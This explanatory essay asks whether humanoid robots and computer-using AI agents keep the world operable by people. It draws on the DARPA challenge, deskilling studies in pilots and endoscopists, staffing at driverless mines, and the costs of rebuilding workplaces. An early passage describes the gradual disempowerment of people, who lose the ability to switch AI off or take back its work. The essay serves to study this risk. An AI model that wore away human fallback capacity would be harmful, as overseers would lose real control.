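# Will humanoid robots and computer-using AI agents keep the world operable by people?

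## The argument that robots and agents will leave human controls in place

A humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human shape, usually two legs, two arms and a torso. Research laboratories have built humanoids for decades, largely to study walking and grasping. Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Responsible Humanoids* that the word "humanoid" has come to suggest a general-purpose robot, one that can do many different jobs in places built for people. Falling prices have contributed to this. The Chinese company Unitree was selling its G1 for $16,000 when they wrote, whereas a humanoid might have cost millions ten years earlier. The jobs humanoids actually do are still simple, such as lifting a bin, carrying it across a factory floor and setting it down, as a robot from the American company Agility Robotics does.

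The software counterpart is a GUI agent, which works through the graphical user interface, the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) proposed ordering groceries as one use for an early GUI agent. The AI model receives a picture of the shop's web page, picks an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a word, and then receives a new picture showing the result. This cycle repeats until the order is ready. The set of possible actions is small. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* (2026), a manual for developers, lists 17, including taking a screenshot, zooming in, dragging and scrolling.

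An application programming interface (API) is the older way for one program to operate another, using a set of defined calls that need no screen. The same grocery order sent through an API would be a short structured message with product numbers, quantities and an address. This works only if the shop offers an API and lets the agent use it, whereas a GUI agent can use the shop's existing customer website.

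Humanoids and GUI agents can both work through human interfaces, meaning the controls, displays and working space made for a person, such as a driver's cab or a screen with buttons. The preservation argument is that if the machines use door handles, steering wheels and on-screen buttons, those things will stay, and people could one day take the work back. Its conclusion is that the world will remain human-operable, which means that available people could run its systems themselves, at a useful rate, through controls that exist and work.

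The power to switch off an AI system is of little use if nothing can replace it, so it matters whether people can take the work back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests how this could build up, with everyone needing more automation to keep pace with automated operations and people losing the skills to reassert command. Writers on AI risk call this kind of slow loss of control gradual disempowerment. Both works describe what could happen, and the first adds that tested fallbacks and retained expertise can make an interruption less disruptive. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for firms that depend on AI, raises the same worry as an operational risk. It calls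 a human fallback (people taking over when the automation fails) "fictional" if the firm has closed the manual process or let it decay.

### The four premises

The preservation argument needs four premises, each of which raises questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. General-purpose machines will do much of the automated work. The alternative is a purpose-built machine, designed for one kind of task and with no need to fit a human workplace. The test is what humanoids do in workplaces today, and when it pays an owner to rebuild the workplace instead.
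2. General-purpose machines will do this work through human interfaces, because the world is already built that way. New vehicles and sites can test this, since their designers choose whether to include a place for an operator. So can experiments in which AI agents do the same task through a screen and through direct commands.
3. Owners and manufacturers will maintain and renew the interfaces that machines use. The difficult moment comes at replacement, when a truck maker decides whether to fit a cab, or a software maker decides whether to design another set of screens for a product that agents mostly use.
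4. Where interfaces survive, people can take over again. Here the questions are what people need besides the controls, and whether employers will go on keeping such people once machines can do their jobs.

Evidence for one premise can easily be mistaken for evidence for the next. For example, a GUI agent uses an insurer's website in 2026 because the website already exists. That is weak evidence that the insurer will pay to redesign the site in 2035 if hardly any people visit it. Human controls can also survive without humanoids, because a company that retrofits an existing machine with automation usually leaves the controls in place.

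Roboticists have doubts about the first premise. At a conference debate that Nautilus described in 2026, thousands of attendees voted on whether humanoids would replace most workers by 2050. The vast majority voted no before the debate, and an even larger majority voted no at the end. The vote is only informed opinion, and it is compatible with the premise, which concerns the share of automated work that general-purpose machines will do. That share could be large even if the total amount of automated work is small.

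### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The second premise has the longest history. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that research groups have spent decades trying to make humanoids walk, handle objects and interact with people in environments built for humans. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, gave this reasoning official backing. *DARPA Unveils Robotics Grand Challenge* (Gianchandani, 2012) reported that in April 2012 the agency offered a $2 million prize and up to $32 million for related research. It wanted robots that could work in "dangerous, degraded, human-engineered environments" and use human tools, from hand tools to vehicles.

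The announcement outlined eight tasks. In order, the robot would drive a utility vehicle to the site, cross rubble on foot, clear debris from an entrance, open a door, climb an industrial ladder, break through a concrete panel with a tool, find and close a valve near a leaking pipe, and replace a component such as a cooling pump. Apart from the rubble and debris, nearly everything on the course was made for people to use or repair.

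The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan motivated the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, told reporters that the explosions there would not have occurred if someone had been able to vent the reactors in the first 24 hours (Robohub, *DARPA’s Virtual Robotics Challenge a practical step forward on the long road*, 2013). He said people tried, but radiation forced them to turn back. DARPA consulted first-response experts, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who pointed to the need for robots to handle doors, steep stairs, rough ground and whatever tools were at the site. Pratt and Manzo (2013), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge*, also wanted the robots to take commands from people without specialised training.

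Pratt argued that robots should be able to use human tools because nobody knows where the next disaster will strike. A robot must be ready to use whatever it finds there, and "at least for the foreseeable future, those are tools for people to use". Pratt was describing existing equipment, not predicting that engineers would keep adding to it. The argument also depends on not knowing the site in advance, since a rescue team cannot refit a building before it knows which building will burn. A warehouse owner can lay out the floor for any machine that is profitable to use. The case for human-compatible robots is therefore strongest in emergencies and considerably weaker in the planned, repetitive work that makes up most automation.

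Fukushima is also an awkward example for the fourth premise. People were willing to do the venting but could not safely get to it, so for those hours they could not operate a system built for human operators.

The competition began with a simulated round in June 2013, followed by physical trials that December and a final in June 2015. DARPA reported on the programme's website that 16 teams attempted eight tasks at the trials in Florida, where the Japanese company SCHAFT led with 27 of 32 possible points. Twenty-three teams reached the final in California, on a course that included driving, tripping circuit breakers, turning valves and climbing stairs. Team KAIST from South Korea won with its robot DRC-Hubo, which scored 8 points in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Two slower teams also scored 8, and four scored nothing. These results showed that a robot could use a set of equipment built for people,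 slowly and under human supervision. The competition did not test cost, and Pratt acknowledged in the Robohub interview that the economics remained an open question, including how much a country would spend on rare disasters.

DARPA's challenge required robots to be compatible with human equipment, but they did not need a human shape to achieve this. DARPA's *Innovation in Human-supervised Robotic Technology* describes CHIMP, from Carnegie Mellon University, as near-human in form but statically stable, so it did not need complex control to keep its balance. RoboSimian, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had four interchangeable limbs that served as both arms and legs. CHIMP finished third in the final and RoboSimian fifth.

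### The same reasoning in companies

Humanoid makers have since turned what was a requirement for rescue robots into a business case. Figure's *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI*, the founding plan of an American humanoid company, distinguishes two ways to make robots useful: build an environment for the robots, or build robots for the human environment. Figure chose the second, arguing that one humanoid with a "general interface" could do the work of millions of specialised types of robot, which states the first two premises clearly. In OODA Loop's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains why his company is making humanoid robots*, Huang, who heads the chip company, similarly says that "we built the world for ourselves", including car production lines. *From Production Logistics to Smart Manufacturing* (2025), a plan for a new league in the RoboCup robot competitions, applies the same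 reasoning to factories, where older production machines have buttons, touch screens, levers and staircases that robots with simpler bodies are not suited to.

*Yes, We Do Want Humanoid Robots*, a post on the blog Pointers Gone Wild, answers the usual objection that wheels would be cheaper. Even if a wheeled base saved 20 per cent, the buyer would have a robot that could not climb stairs, get into a car unaided or easily reach a cable under a desk, and that would need help from the people it was supposed to help. This conclusion depends on the 20 per cent figure, which is a guess, and on the customer wanting one robot for everything. An owner with a flat floor and a single task loses nothing by buying a wheeled robot.

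Lemaignan and colleagues collect three reasons that advocates give for the human shape: it is the most efficient form for doing undesirable or short-staffed jobs in human workplaces; humanoids are general-purpose systems that can do everything people can; and they are a form of "physical AI" that will open the next stage of the global AI race. Only the first concerns human interfaces. Huang and the blog post add that humanoids can learn from the plentiful recordings of human movement. That would favour a human-shaped robot even in a plant with no human controls, so even if humanoids are a great success, door handles and levers need not be the cause.

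Lemaignan and colleagues question this whole argument. They find few real use cases, point out that a two-legged machine uses energy just to stay upright, and call the field hype, meaning that expectations exceed readiness. Their critique is ethical and doesn't compare costs, so it can't settle whether humanoids will make economic sense. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said that every humanoid then had to operate inside a work cell, with a waist-high barrier separating it from people. This counts against the simple sales pitch that humanoids fit into human workplaces without changes to the workplace.

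Software developers arrived at the same reasoning a little later. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (2024), published when the company released its first model able to operate a desktop, said that developers had until then made special tools to fit the model, but could now "make the model fit the tools". OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) called the screen, mouse and keyboard a "universal interface" that would let an agent use the many niche programs for which nobody had built a specialised connection.

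The obvious weakness of those early systems was their lack of skill, which later systems have largely overcome. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score about 72 per cent, Anthropic's 2024 model scored 14.9 per cent and OpenAI's 2025 agent scored 38.1 per cent. A later OpenAI model scored 75 per cent, according to Greyling's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Computer Use Agent*.

However, an agent that can use a screen will not necessarily use one for everything. Anthropic's manual recommends a separate browser tool for tasks that stay inside web pages, because it reads and acts on the page itself and needs no full desktop. The manual's first example also gives the model a command line. In Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, an imagined insurance agent uses APIs to read the claim from a file store and to get written instructions from another service. It uses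 a human interface, the insurer's web portal, only to submit the claim.

### From easier deployment to taking the work back

These proponents all argue that a machine that fits existing buildings and programs can start work sooner, because nobody has to rebuild anything first. This is a sensible claim about deployment, but it does not address whether people could resume the work. Huang, the RoboCup planners and the blog post do not conclude that people could, and that conclusion is not among the three reasons that Lemaignan and colleagues collected. No published statement seems to contain all four premises of the preservation argument. The argument is a reconstruction that combines the proponents' case for easy deployment with a hope about reversibility that few of them express.

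Figure comes closest on the first two premises, but in its plan it expects that "humans could leave the loop altogether" as robots learn to build other robots, and it counts this as a gain because prices would fall. A company can, without contradiction, want both robots that fit the human world and a world that needs fewer human workers.

Critics of humanoids mostly challenge the premise about human interfaces by looking at what owners will build next. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* grants that most factories suit human beings, down to conveyor belts at hand height and warning lights meant for human eyes, but argues for industrial robots in future factories. BBC Science Focus' *It isn't always the best idea to design robots* takes up roboticist Laurel Riek's suggestion to spend the money on making buildings more accessible to wheelchairs, walkers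 and pushchairs, which would also let simple wheeled robots in. The preservation argument ties human access to humanoids, but Riek's suggestion implies that rebuilding a place for machines can make it usable by more people than before, without humanoids.

The closest thing to a working example of the fourth premise is OpenAI's software agent Operator. Users could take over its browser at any point, and OpenAI trained it to hand control back when it got stuck or reached a login, a payment or a CAPTCHA. The handover needed no preparation because the person and the agent shared one web page. It was also easier because someone taking over a grocery order, for example, already knew how to buy groceries and had only one order to finish. A claims office that had left its filing to agents for years could open the insurer's portal just as easily, but it might have several thousand claims waiting and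 nobody left who knew how to file them.

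## What people need in order to run a system themselves

The claims office with several thousand waiting claims has a portal with every button in place, and its staff still could not do the work. "Human-operable" therefore has to mean more than that the buttons are there. If available people are to run a system themselves at a useful rate, six conditions must hold at once:

1. A person can reach the place where the controls are, and survive there.
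2. The controls exist and work.
3. A person can read the system's state from displays, gauges or a direct view.
4. The pace and number of actions are within human limits.
5. Enough trained people are available.
6. Those people have the authority and credentials to act, whether that means a licence, a manager's permission or a password.

The first three concern the human interface. The last three, pace, people and authority, depend instead on how much work there is, whom the employer has kept, and what the rules allow. If a humanoid turns a valve every day, the owner has a reason to maintain the valve, but nobody gets practice turning it. So even if the preservation argument is right that interfaces will survive, its fourth premise, that people can then take over again, needs separate support.

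A single failure is enough to make a system inoperable. At Fukushima there were people willing to vent the reactors, and radiation stopped them.

People can use automation and still run a system themselves, as a crew does when it runs a chemical plant with thermostats and ordinary control loops. What counts as a "useful rate" depends on what the system is for. A parcel depot at a tenth of its normal speed is nearly worthless to its owner, but a pharmacy at a tenth of its speed might still get insulin to everyone who needs it. Any claim that a system is human-operable should therefore specify the rate at which people can run it.

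### Oversight, emergency stops and safety around machines

Human oversight means that a person watches an automated system and can correct or veto what it does. A person can do this without being able to do the system's work themselves, as Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more factors and more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened.

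A system can also be operable by people when nobody oversees it. Suppose an AI agent took over the orders at a small web shop last month, and nobody checks what it does. The owner could still run the shop tomorrow, because they billed and packed every order themselves until the agent took over.

An emergency stop requires even less of people. Chemical plants have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when pressure, temperature or gas readings cross a limit, usually within seconds and without anyone's help. The plant is then safe but produces nothing. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap. But someone or something has to keep flying an aircraft that is in the air. Hospitals and power grids also have to keep running, so a stop button is a poor substitute for a crew there.

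The safety of people nearby is also separate from whether people can run a system themselves. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites incident records from BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia. The overall rate of haul-truck incidents there fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which driverless haul trucks arrived. That is a large gain for everyone who works in the pit, but it doesn't show whether anyone could drive the trucks.

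The preparations at Bagdad, Freeport-McMoRan's copper mine in Arizona, had the same purpose. The company's *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project* (2025) describes planned tests of whether driverless trucks stop for obstacles, two tunnels that let light vehicles bypass the driverless zone, and a simulator for people whose jobs involve driving in the pit. They use the simulator to practice driving a Ford F-250 pickup among driverless haul trucks, but it does not teach them to drive the haul trucks.

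### Three hard cases

Bainbridge's main subject was a plant with a full control room but no practised crew. Earlier studies had compared how experienced and novice process operators move a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while with novices it swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching the automation may now control the plant like a novice. People also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

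Knowledge also fades, and classroom teaching doesn't replace it, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Some of this knowledge is never written down, and chip factories are an extreme case. An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of this. Someone who must step in suddenly has to act knowing very little about the plant's current state.

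Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. If so, people can run a plant themselves for its first decade or two and then lose the ability for lack of training, even if the controls stay the same. Better technology does not seem to have removed the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but Bainbridge's ironies remained.

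The next case is a website whose pages all work but which receives more orders than its staff could process by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents process 50,000 orders a day and a person would need six minutes for each. Doing the same work by hand would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people on eight-hour shifts. An office of 20 people could process 1,600 orders a day, about 3 per cent, so the business is not human-operable at anything like its normal rate.

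The owner could in principle solve this by hiring more people to share the work, but more people can't react any faster. Bainbridge gave the example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, in which some failures develop within seconds. Such failures need a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, nobody should build the process. People can still run a system that needs some automatic responses, provided those responses are separate from the AI that people want to replace.

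Machines that people can steer only by remote control are harder to classify. In a trade article on mining, Pitts (2026) distinguishes a tele-remote machine, which depends on a person for its key movements, from an autonomous one, which carries out a defined task with little intervention. A tele-remote drill with no seat can meet all six conditions, because the operator only has to reach the control room, which is usually safer than the pit. A cabless vehicle, which has no driving position, could qualify in the same way. But the network is then part of the controls, and when it fails, nobody can climb aboard and operate the machine.

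Remote control also makes it easy to overestimate how many machines people could run without automation. According to Pitts, the mining company Rio Tinto has 40 autonomous drills in Western Australia, and a controller in Perth can plan the work of up to eight from one console, so five controllers could plan for all 40. If the automation failed and every drill needed its own remote operator, the company would need 40 people and 40 consoles. With only five of each, it could run five drills.

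### Drivers for 33 trucks

The number of people needed to take over a system is fairly easy to estimate from working hours. For example, a mine might run 33 haul trucks with cabs around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so each truck needs four drivers working an average of 42 hours a week. Holidays, illness and training might take up 10 to 20 per cent of their paid time, which raises the figure to between four and a half and five. At four to five drivers per truck, the fleet needs about 130 to 165 people. This is a rough estimate, not a published industry ratio. It assumes that every truck is always in use, so a mine with some trucks in the workshop might manage with somewhat fewer drivers.

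Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Fleet Conversion Fully Implemented* (2025) reports that all 33 driverless trucks at the Bagdad mine had been running since August 2025. Seven trucks with drivers were still working in a separate part of the mine, and the company planned to park them at the end of 2025. By May 2026, the driverless fleet had moved more than 50 million tons of material, according to Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026).

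Freeport's account gives a partial check on the estimate of four to five drivers per truck. The mine had more than 200 haul-truck drivers when the company announced the conversion, and 217 had found new roles by mid-September 2025. Dividing those 217 drivers by 40 trucks (33 converted and seven others) gives 5.4 per truck. The old fleet may have been a different size, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think the estimate is too high.

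For a mine that has automated its haulage, Bagdad is close to the best possible starting point for a return to human drivers. Its trucks are ordinary Caterpillar machines with a conversion kit. The first truck to receive all the equipment kept working with a driver for a while afterwards, so the retrofit did not remove its controls. Freeport also widened the roads, which should not cause problems for human drivers. Freeport says it kept its promise that no driver would lose a job with the company because of the conversion.

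Even so, the mine could not easily call back all 217 former drivers. About 80 now operate shovels and other equipment, and another 15 work on the autonomous system. Shovels still need operators, so calling the 80 back would leave nobody to load the trucks. If both groups stayed where they are, about 120 former drivers would be available from other jobs, slightly fewer than the lower estimate of 132. The mine could probably keep most of the fleet moving if all of them agreed to return and their new departments could spare them. This will get harder each year as people retire, move away or get out of practice. A mine that had dismissed its drivers would have to recruit all the drivers it needed.

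The outside labour market is the other source of drivers. MINE Magazine reported in August 2026 that more than 3,800 driverless haul trucks were working in surface mines worldwide by 2025. At four to five drivers per truck, running them all manually would take roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. The magazine also cites an Australian projection that jobs for truck drivers, welders and flame cutters will shrink by over a tenth by 2028. A drop of that size would still leave plenty of drivers for one mine with a local fault. It's much less clear that there would be enough if a flaw in shared software stopped many fleets in the same week, because the mines would be competing for the same drivers.

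People who are available and trained may still lack permission. Aviation ties permission to practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes rules under which a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months. In software, if a firm has given filing rights only to its agent's account, an experienced clerk can open the form and fill it in correctly but can't send it.

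### How much skill people lose

Bainbridge argued largely from what psychologists already knew about skill and memory. Later researchers tested the argument on people at work, and airline pilots are among the best studied.

Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a flight simulator and switched off the automation in stages. The pilots could still steer and read instruments mostly well, though only two ever practised without the autopilot and the display that shows how to steer. Their navigation was much worse. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it, and only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. When the experimenters made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning activated.

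The sample was small and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so we can't tell how much of this was decline. Casner and colleagues also had an experimenter ask the pilots about every two minutes while they flew what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Following what the automation is doing may therefore preserve some skill, if people can keep it up.

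Steering seems to suffer a little too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew farther from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann scored smaller deviations.

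A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues summarise, is closer to what happens when a machine takes over a whole job. The researchers trained pilots, stopped them flying altogether for four months, then tested them. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and recognising abnormal situations. If haul trucks are like aircraft, a former driver could probably still steer one after a year away, but would find it harder to know the mine's current layout and what to do when the brakes overheat.

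The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some dates but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compares examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after.

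The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later period. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for 27.6 years on average.

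The study was observational and other things changed at the same time, so it can't show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took on more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues list other limits, including a single AI system, no blinding and too few procedures to judge individual doctors. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance when unusually high results return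 to normal.

Examinations with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of cases, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain why the aided examinations did no better than the earlier unaided ones, while a change in patients or workload might.

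In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had shifted their effort. With a tool to point out growths, doctors might focus less on searching and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. In their view, this shift is dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is unavailable. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and other letters, describing their own work as hypothesis-generating and asking for better trials.

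A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Overall, the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before using AI, 31.5 per cent with it and 30.0 per cent after its removal. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two did about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

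Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be a temporary habit that fades once the tool is gone. That would be good news for people taking work back from machines, since their situation would be closer to the Norwegians'. But the doctors in both studies kept steering the instrument and examining patients throughout, and the AI only helped them look. A driver whose truck drives itself, or a clerk whose agent files every claim, gets no such practice.

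*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Even if that result is taken at face value, the doctors' adenoma detection rate fell by about a fifth. They could still run a clinic without AI, though they would miss some adenomas they would once have found.

Unlike the colonoscopy studies, experiments with chatbots can randomly assign people to work with or without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, one group did fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other worked alone. The experimenters then removed the chatbot and gave everyone the same three problems. The group that had had access to GPT-5 solved 71 per cent, and the group that had worked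 alone solved 77 per cent. The gap was larger in the first experiment, 57 against 74 per cent, but its rules for excluding weak participants probably exaggerated the difference.

The people who used the chatbot had missed some practice and perhaps lost some willingness to try, since people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Among chatbot users in the second experiment, those who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as the people who had worked alone, and those who mostly asked for answers did worse. They chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is weaker than the randomized one. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. None of these online volunteers was a trained operator.

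People who stop diagnosing problems and planning will probably lose those skills, but they are less likely to lose well-learned physical skills. We can only guess how much skill people would lose after a few years of complete automation, because these studies did not follow people who had left the work for that long.

Practice is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if managers dismissed that idea. A simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of. For hospitals, Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how staff perform with and without it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has already issued several safety alerts and circulars telling aircraft operators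 that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills.

Workers sometimes get practice by running an automated system by hand. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched it to manual. A company that wants its crew to stay able to run the plant would have to allow some manual operation and pay for it. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

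### Seventy-two hours without AI

A written fallback plan doesn't prove that people can carry it out. One test proposed in discussions of AI safety is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, in the current week. The proposal applies this test to chemical plants, where AI mostly sits on top of ordinary control systems and suggests settings, sorts alarms and predicts faults. When the AI is off, operators still have their conventional screens, hard-wired alarms and written procedures, so the test removes AI but leaves the ordinary automation running.

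The plant would first decide what should trigger turning off the AI, such as corrupted sensor data, erratic behaviour by the AI, a reading close to a safety limit, or an operator's sense that something is wrong. Console operators would have written permission to turn it off without asking a distant technical team. The shift supervisor would decide how long it stays off, and security staff would investigate but could not veto urgent safety decisions. The crew would then aim for a set target, such as stabilising the unit within 30 minutes. Managers would record how long it took, how many errors people made and what share of the staff had ever taken part in such a drill. Afterwards, the AI would at first return only as an adviser, while people kept running the unit and compared their judgement with its suggestions.

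The proposal describes a hypothetical plant where a high-pressure distillation column has had AI assistance for about three years. The AI begins to recommend aggressive settings, the column starts to oscillate, and the operators switch the AI off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer, and one junior operator realises that they have never run it without the AI except in training slides. Bainbridge's argument and the pilot studies make the scenario plausible, but it only illustrates what a drill might find and isn't based on measurements from a real plant.

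An inspector can confirm that a plant's dials work, but a drill also shows whether the crew can keep up, whether enough of them know the process, and whether the person at the console really has permission to act. The plant would have to set a minimum output in advance, or it could pass by slowing almost to a halt. An unannounced drill is a better test, because a company that knows the date can bring in its most experienced people.

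A three-day drill can also miss a shortage of staff. At a mine with 33 haul trucks, 66 drivers could keep every truck running for 72 hours by working 12-hour shifts on three consecutive days. That is half the 132 people needed for normal running, by the lower estimate. The mine would pass the drill but run out of rested drivers within a week or two. A test of whether people could take the work back for good would therefore have to last at least one full cycle of the shift roster.

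## When it pays to rebuild a workplace for machines

Even if a humanoid can do a worker's job at a packing bench, the owner may make more money by replacing the bench with a purpose-built machine. This weakens the second premise of the preservation argument, that machines will work through human interfaces because those interfaces are already everywhere. Whether rebuilding pays depends mostly on how much work the site handles.

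### A break-even rule

The owner should rebuild when

R < v × (g − s) × A

Here R is the one-time cost of the new machinery and layout, including production lost during the work, and v is the number of units handled per year. The cost per unit is g with a general-purpose robot at a human workstation, and s with purpose-built machinery. g includes the robot's purchase price, spread over its working life, because the owner can later move the robot to another job. A is the number of years the owner expects to use the new layout, discounted because money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With a discount rate r and T years of use, A = (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r. Seven years at 9 per cent gives an A of about 5.

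In an invented example, a parcel warehouse has g = $0.50, s = $0.20, A = 5 and R = $1.5 million. Purpose-built machinery saves 30 cents a parcel, so each parcel of yearly volume saves $1.50 over the life of the layout. Dividing $1.5 million by $1.50 gives a threshold of one million parcels a year. A warehouse that handles two million would save $3 million by rebuilding, twice the cost of the rebuild. One that handles 200,000 would save only $300,000, so it should put a general-purpose robot at the existing bench.

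At the threshold, the warehouse saves $300,000 a year and recovers its $1.5 million in five years. Most makers of purpose-built robots promise payback in about that time, according to *Beyond the humanoid hype* (Moulin, 2025). Romain Moulin is chief executive of Exotec, which sells warehouse robots, so the figure comes from a seller. The makers are presumably counting savings over paid workers. Compared with a humanoid that cost less than those workers, their machines would save less and take longer to pay back.

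A gap of 30 cents is also realistic. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) cites internal Amazon documents, seen by the New York Times, estimating that planned automation would save about 30 cents on each item the company picks, packs and delivers. This saving, too, is relative to human workers. Amazon would have no financial reason to use a humanoid that cost more than a worker, so 30 cents is roughly the most it could gain by choosing purpose-built machines over humanoids. With A = 5, a site that ships 100 million items a year could spend up to $150 million to save 30 cents on each.

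If a humanoid can't yet do the task, or costs more than a person, the owner should use the cost of human labour for g. Also, v is the volume of one task, not of everything in the building, so a warehouse might install a machine for the standard boxes that make up most of its trade and keep a few benches for awkward items such as lamps and garden rakes. Many sites will probably end up with a similar mix.

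### Where human layouts should last

By this rule, human layouts should last longest where work is varied, small in scale and housed in old buildings. A repair garage may do a hundred kinds of job, each a few dozen times a year. A separate machine for each job would add its own R and stand idle most of the time, whereas one general-purpose robot could switch between jobs. Old buildings raise R because stairs, low ceilings and thick walls make changes expensive. Short leases lower A because a tenant who may leave in two years has little time to recover the cost.

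Uncertainty also makes it worth paying extra for a robot that can switch jobs, because an owner who doesn't know what the site will be making in three years can't count on a long A. Key (2026) quotes Josef Chen, founder of the restaurant-robotics firm Kaikaku AI, who compares humanoids to a pick-up truck on a construction site. The crew uses a digger to dig, a crane to lift, and the truck for whatever else comes up.

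Commercial kitchens also suit general-purpose robots. *General purpose robots as professional Chefs* (Abraham, 2025) describes a robot from Abraham's company, CloudChef, with two arms on a mobile base. Remote operators and kitchen staff handle whatever it can't do. Because the kitchen still needs its staff, it has to remain usable by them, so for now the robot fits the preservation argument quite well.

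Homes also suit general-purpose robots because, as Key points out, few have room for separate ironing, cooking and gardening robots. But most of the machines already in homes are purpose-built. Moulin asks whether you would rather have a humanoid or a dishwasher wash your dishes, and puts the price of a dishwasher at $1,000. At 300 loads a year and with A at 5, it pays for itself if it saves about 67 cents a load compared with a humanoid at the sink. Somebody still has to load it, and a humanoid could do that. A dishwasher has a door, racks and buttons that people can use, so a purpose-built machine can still have a human interface.

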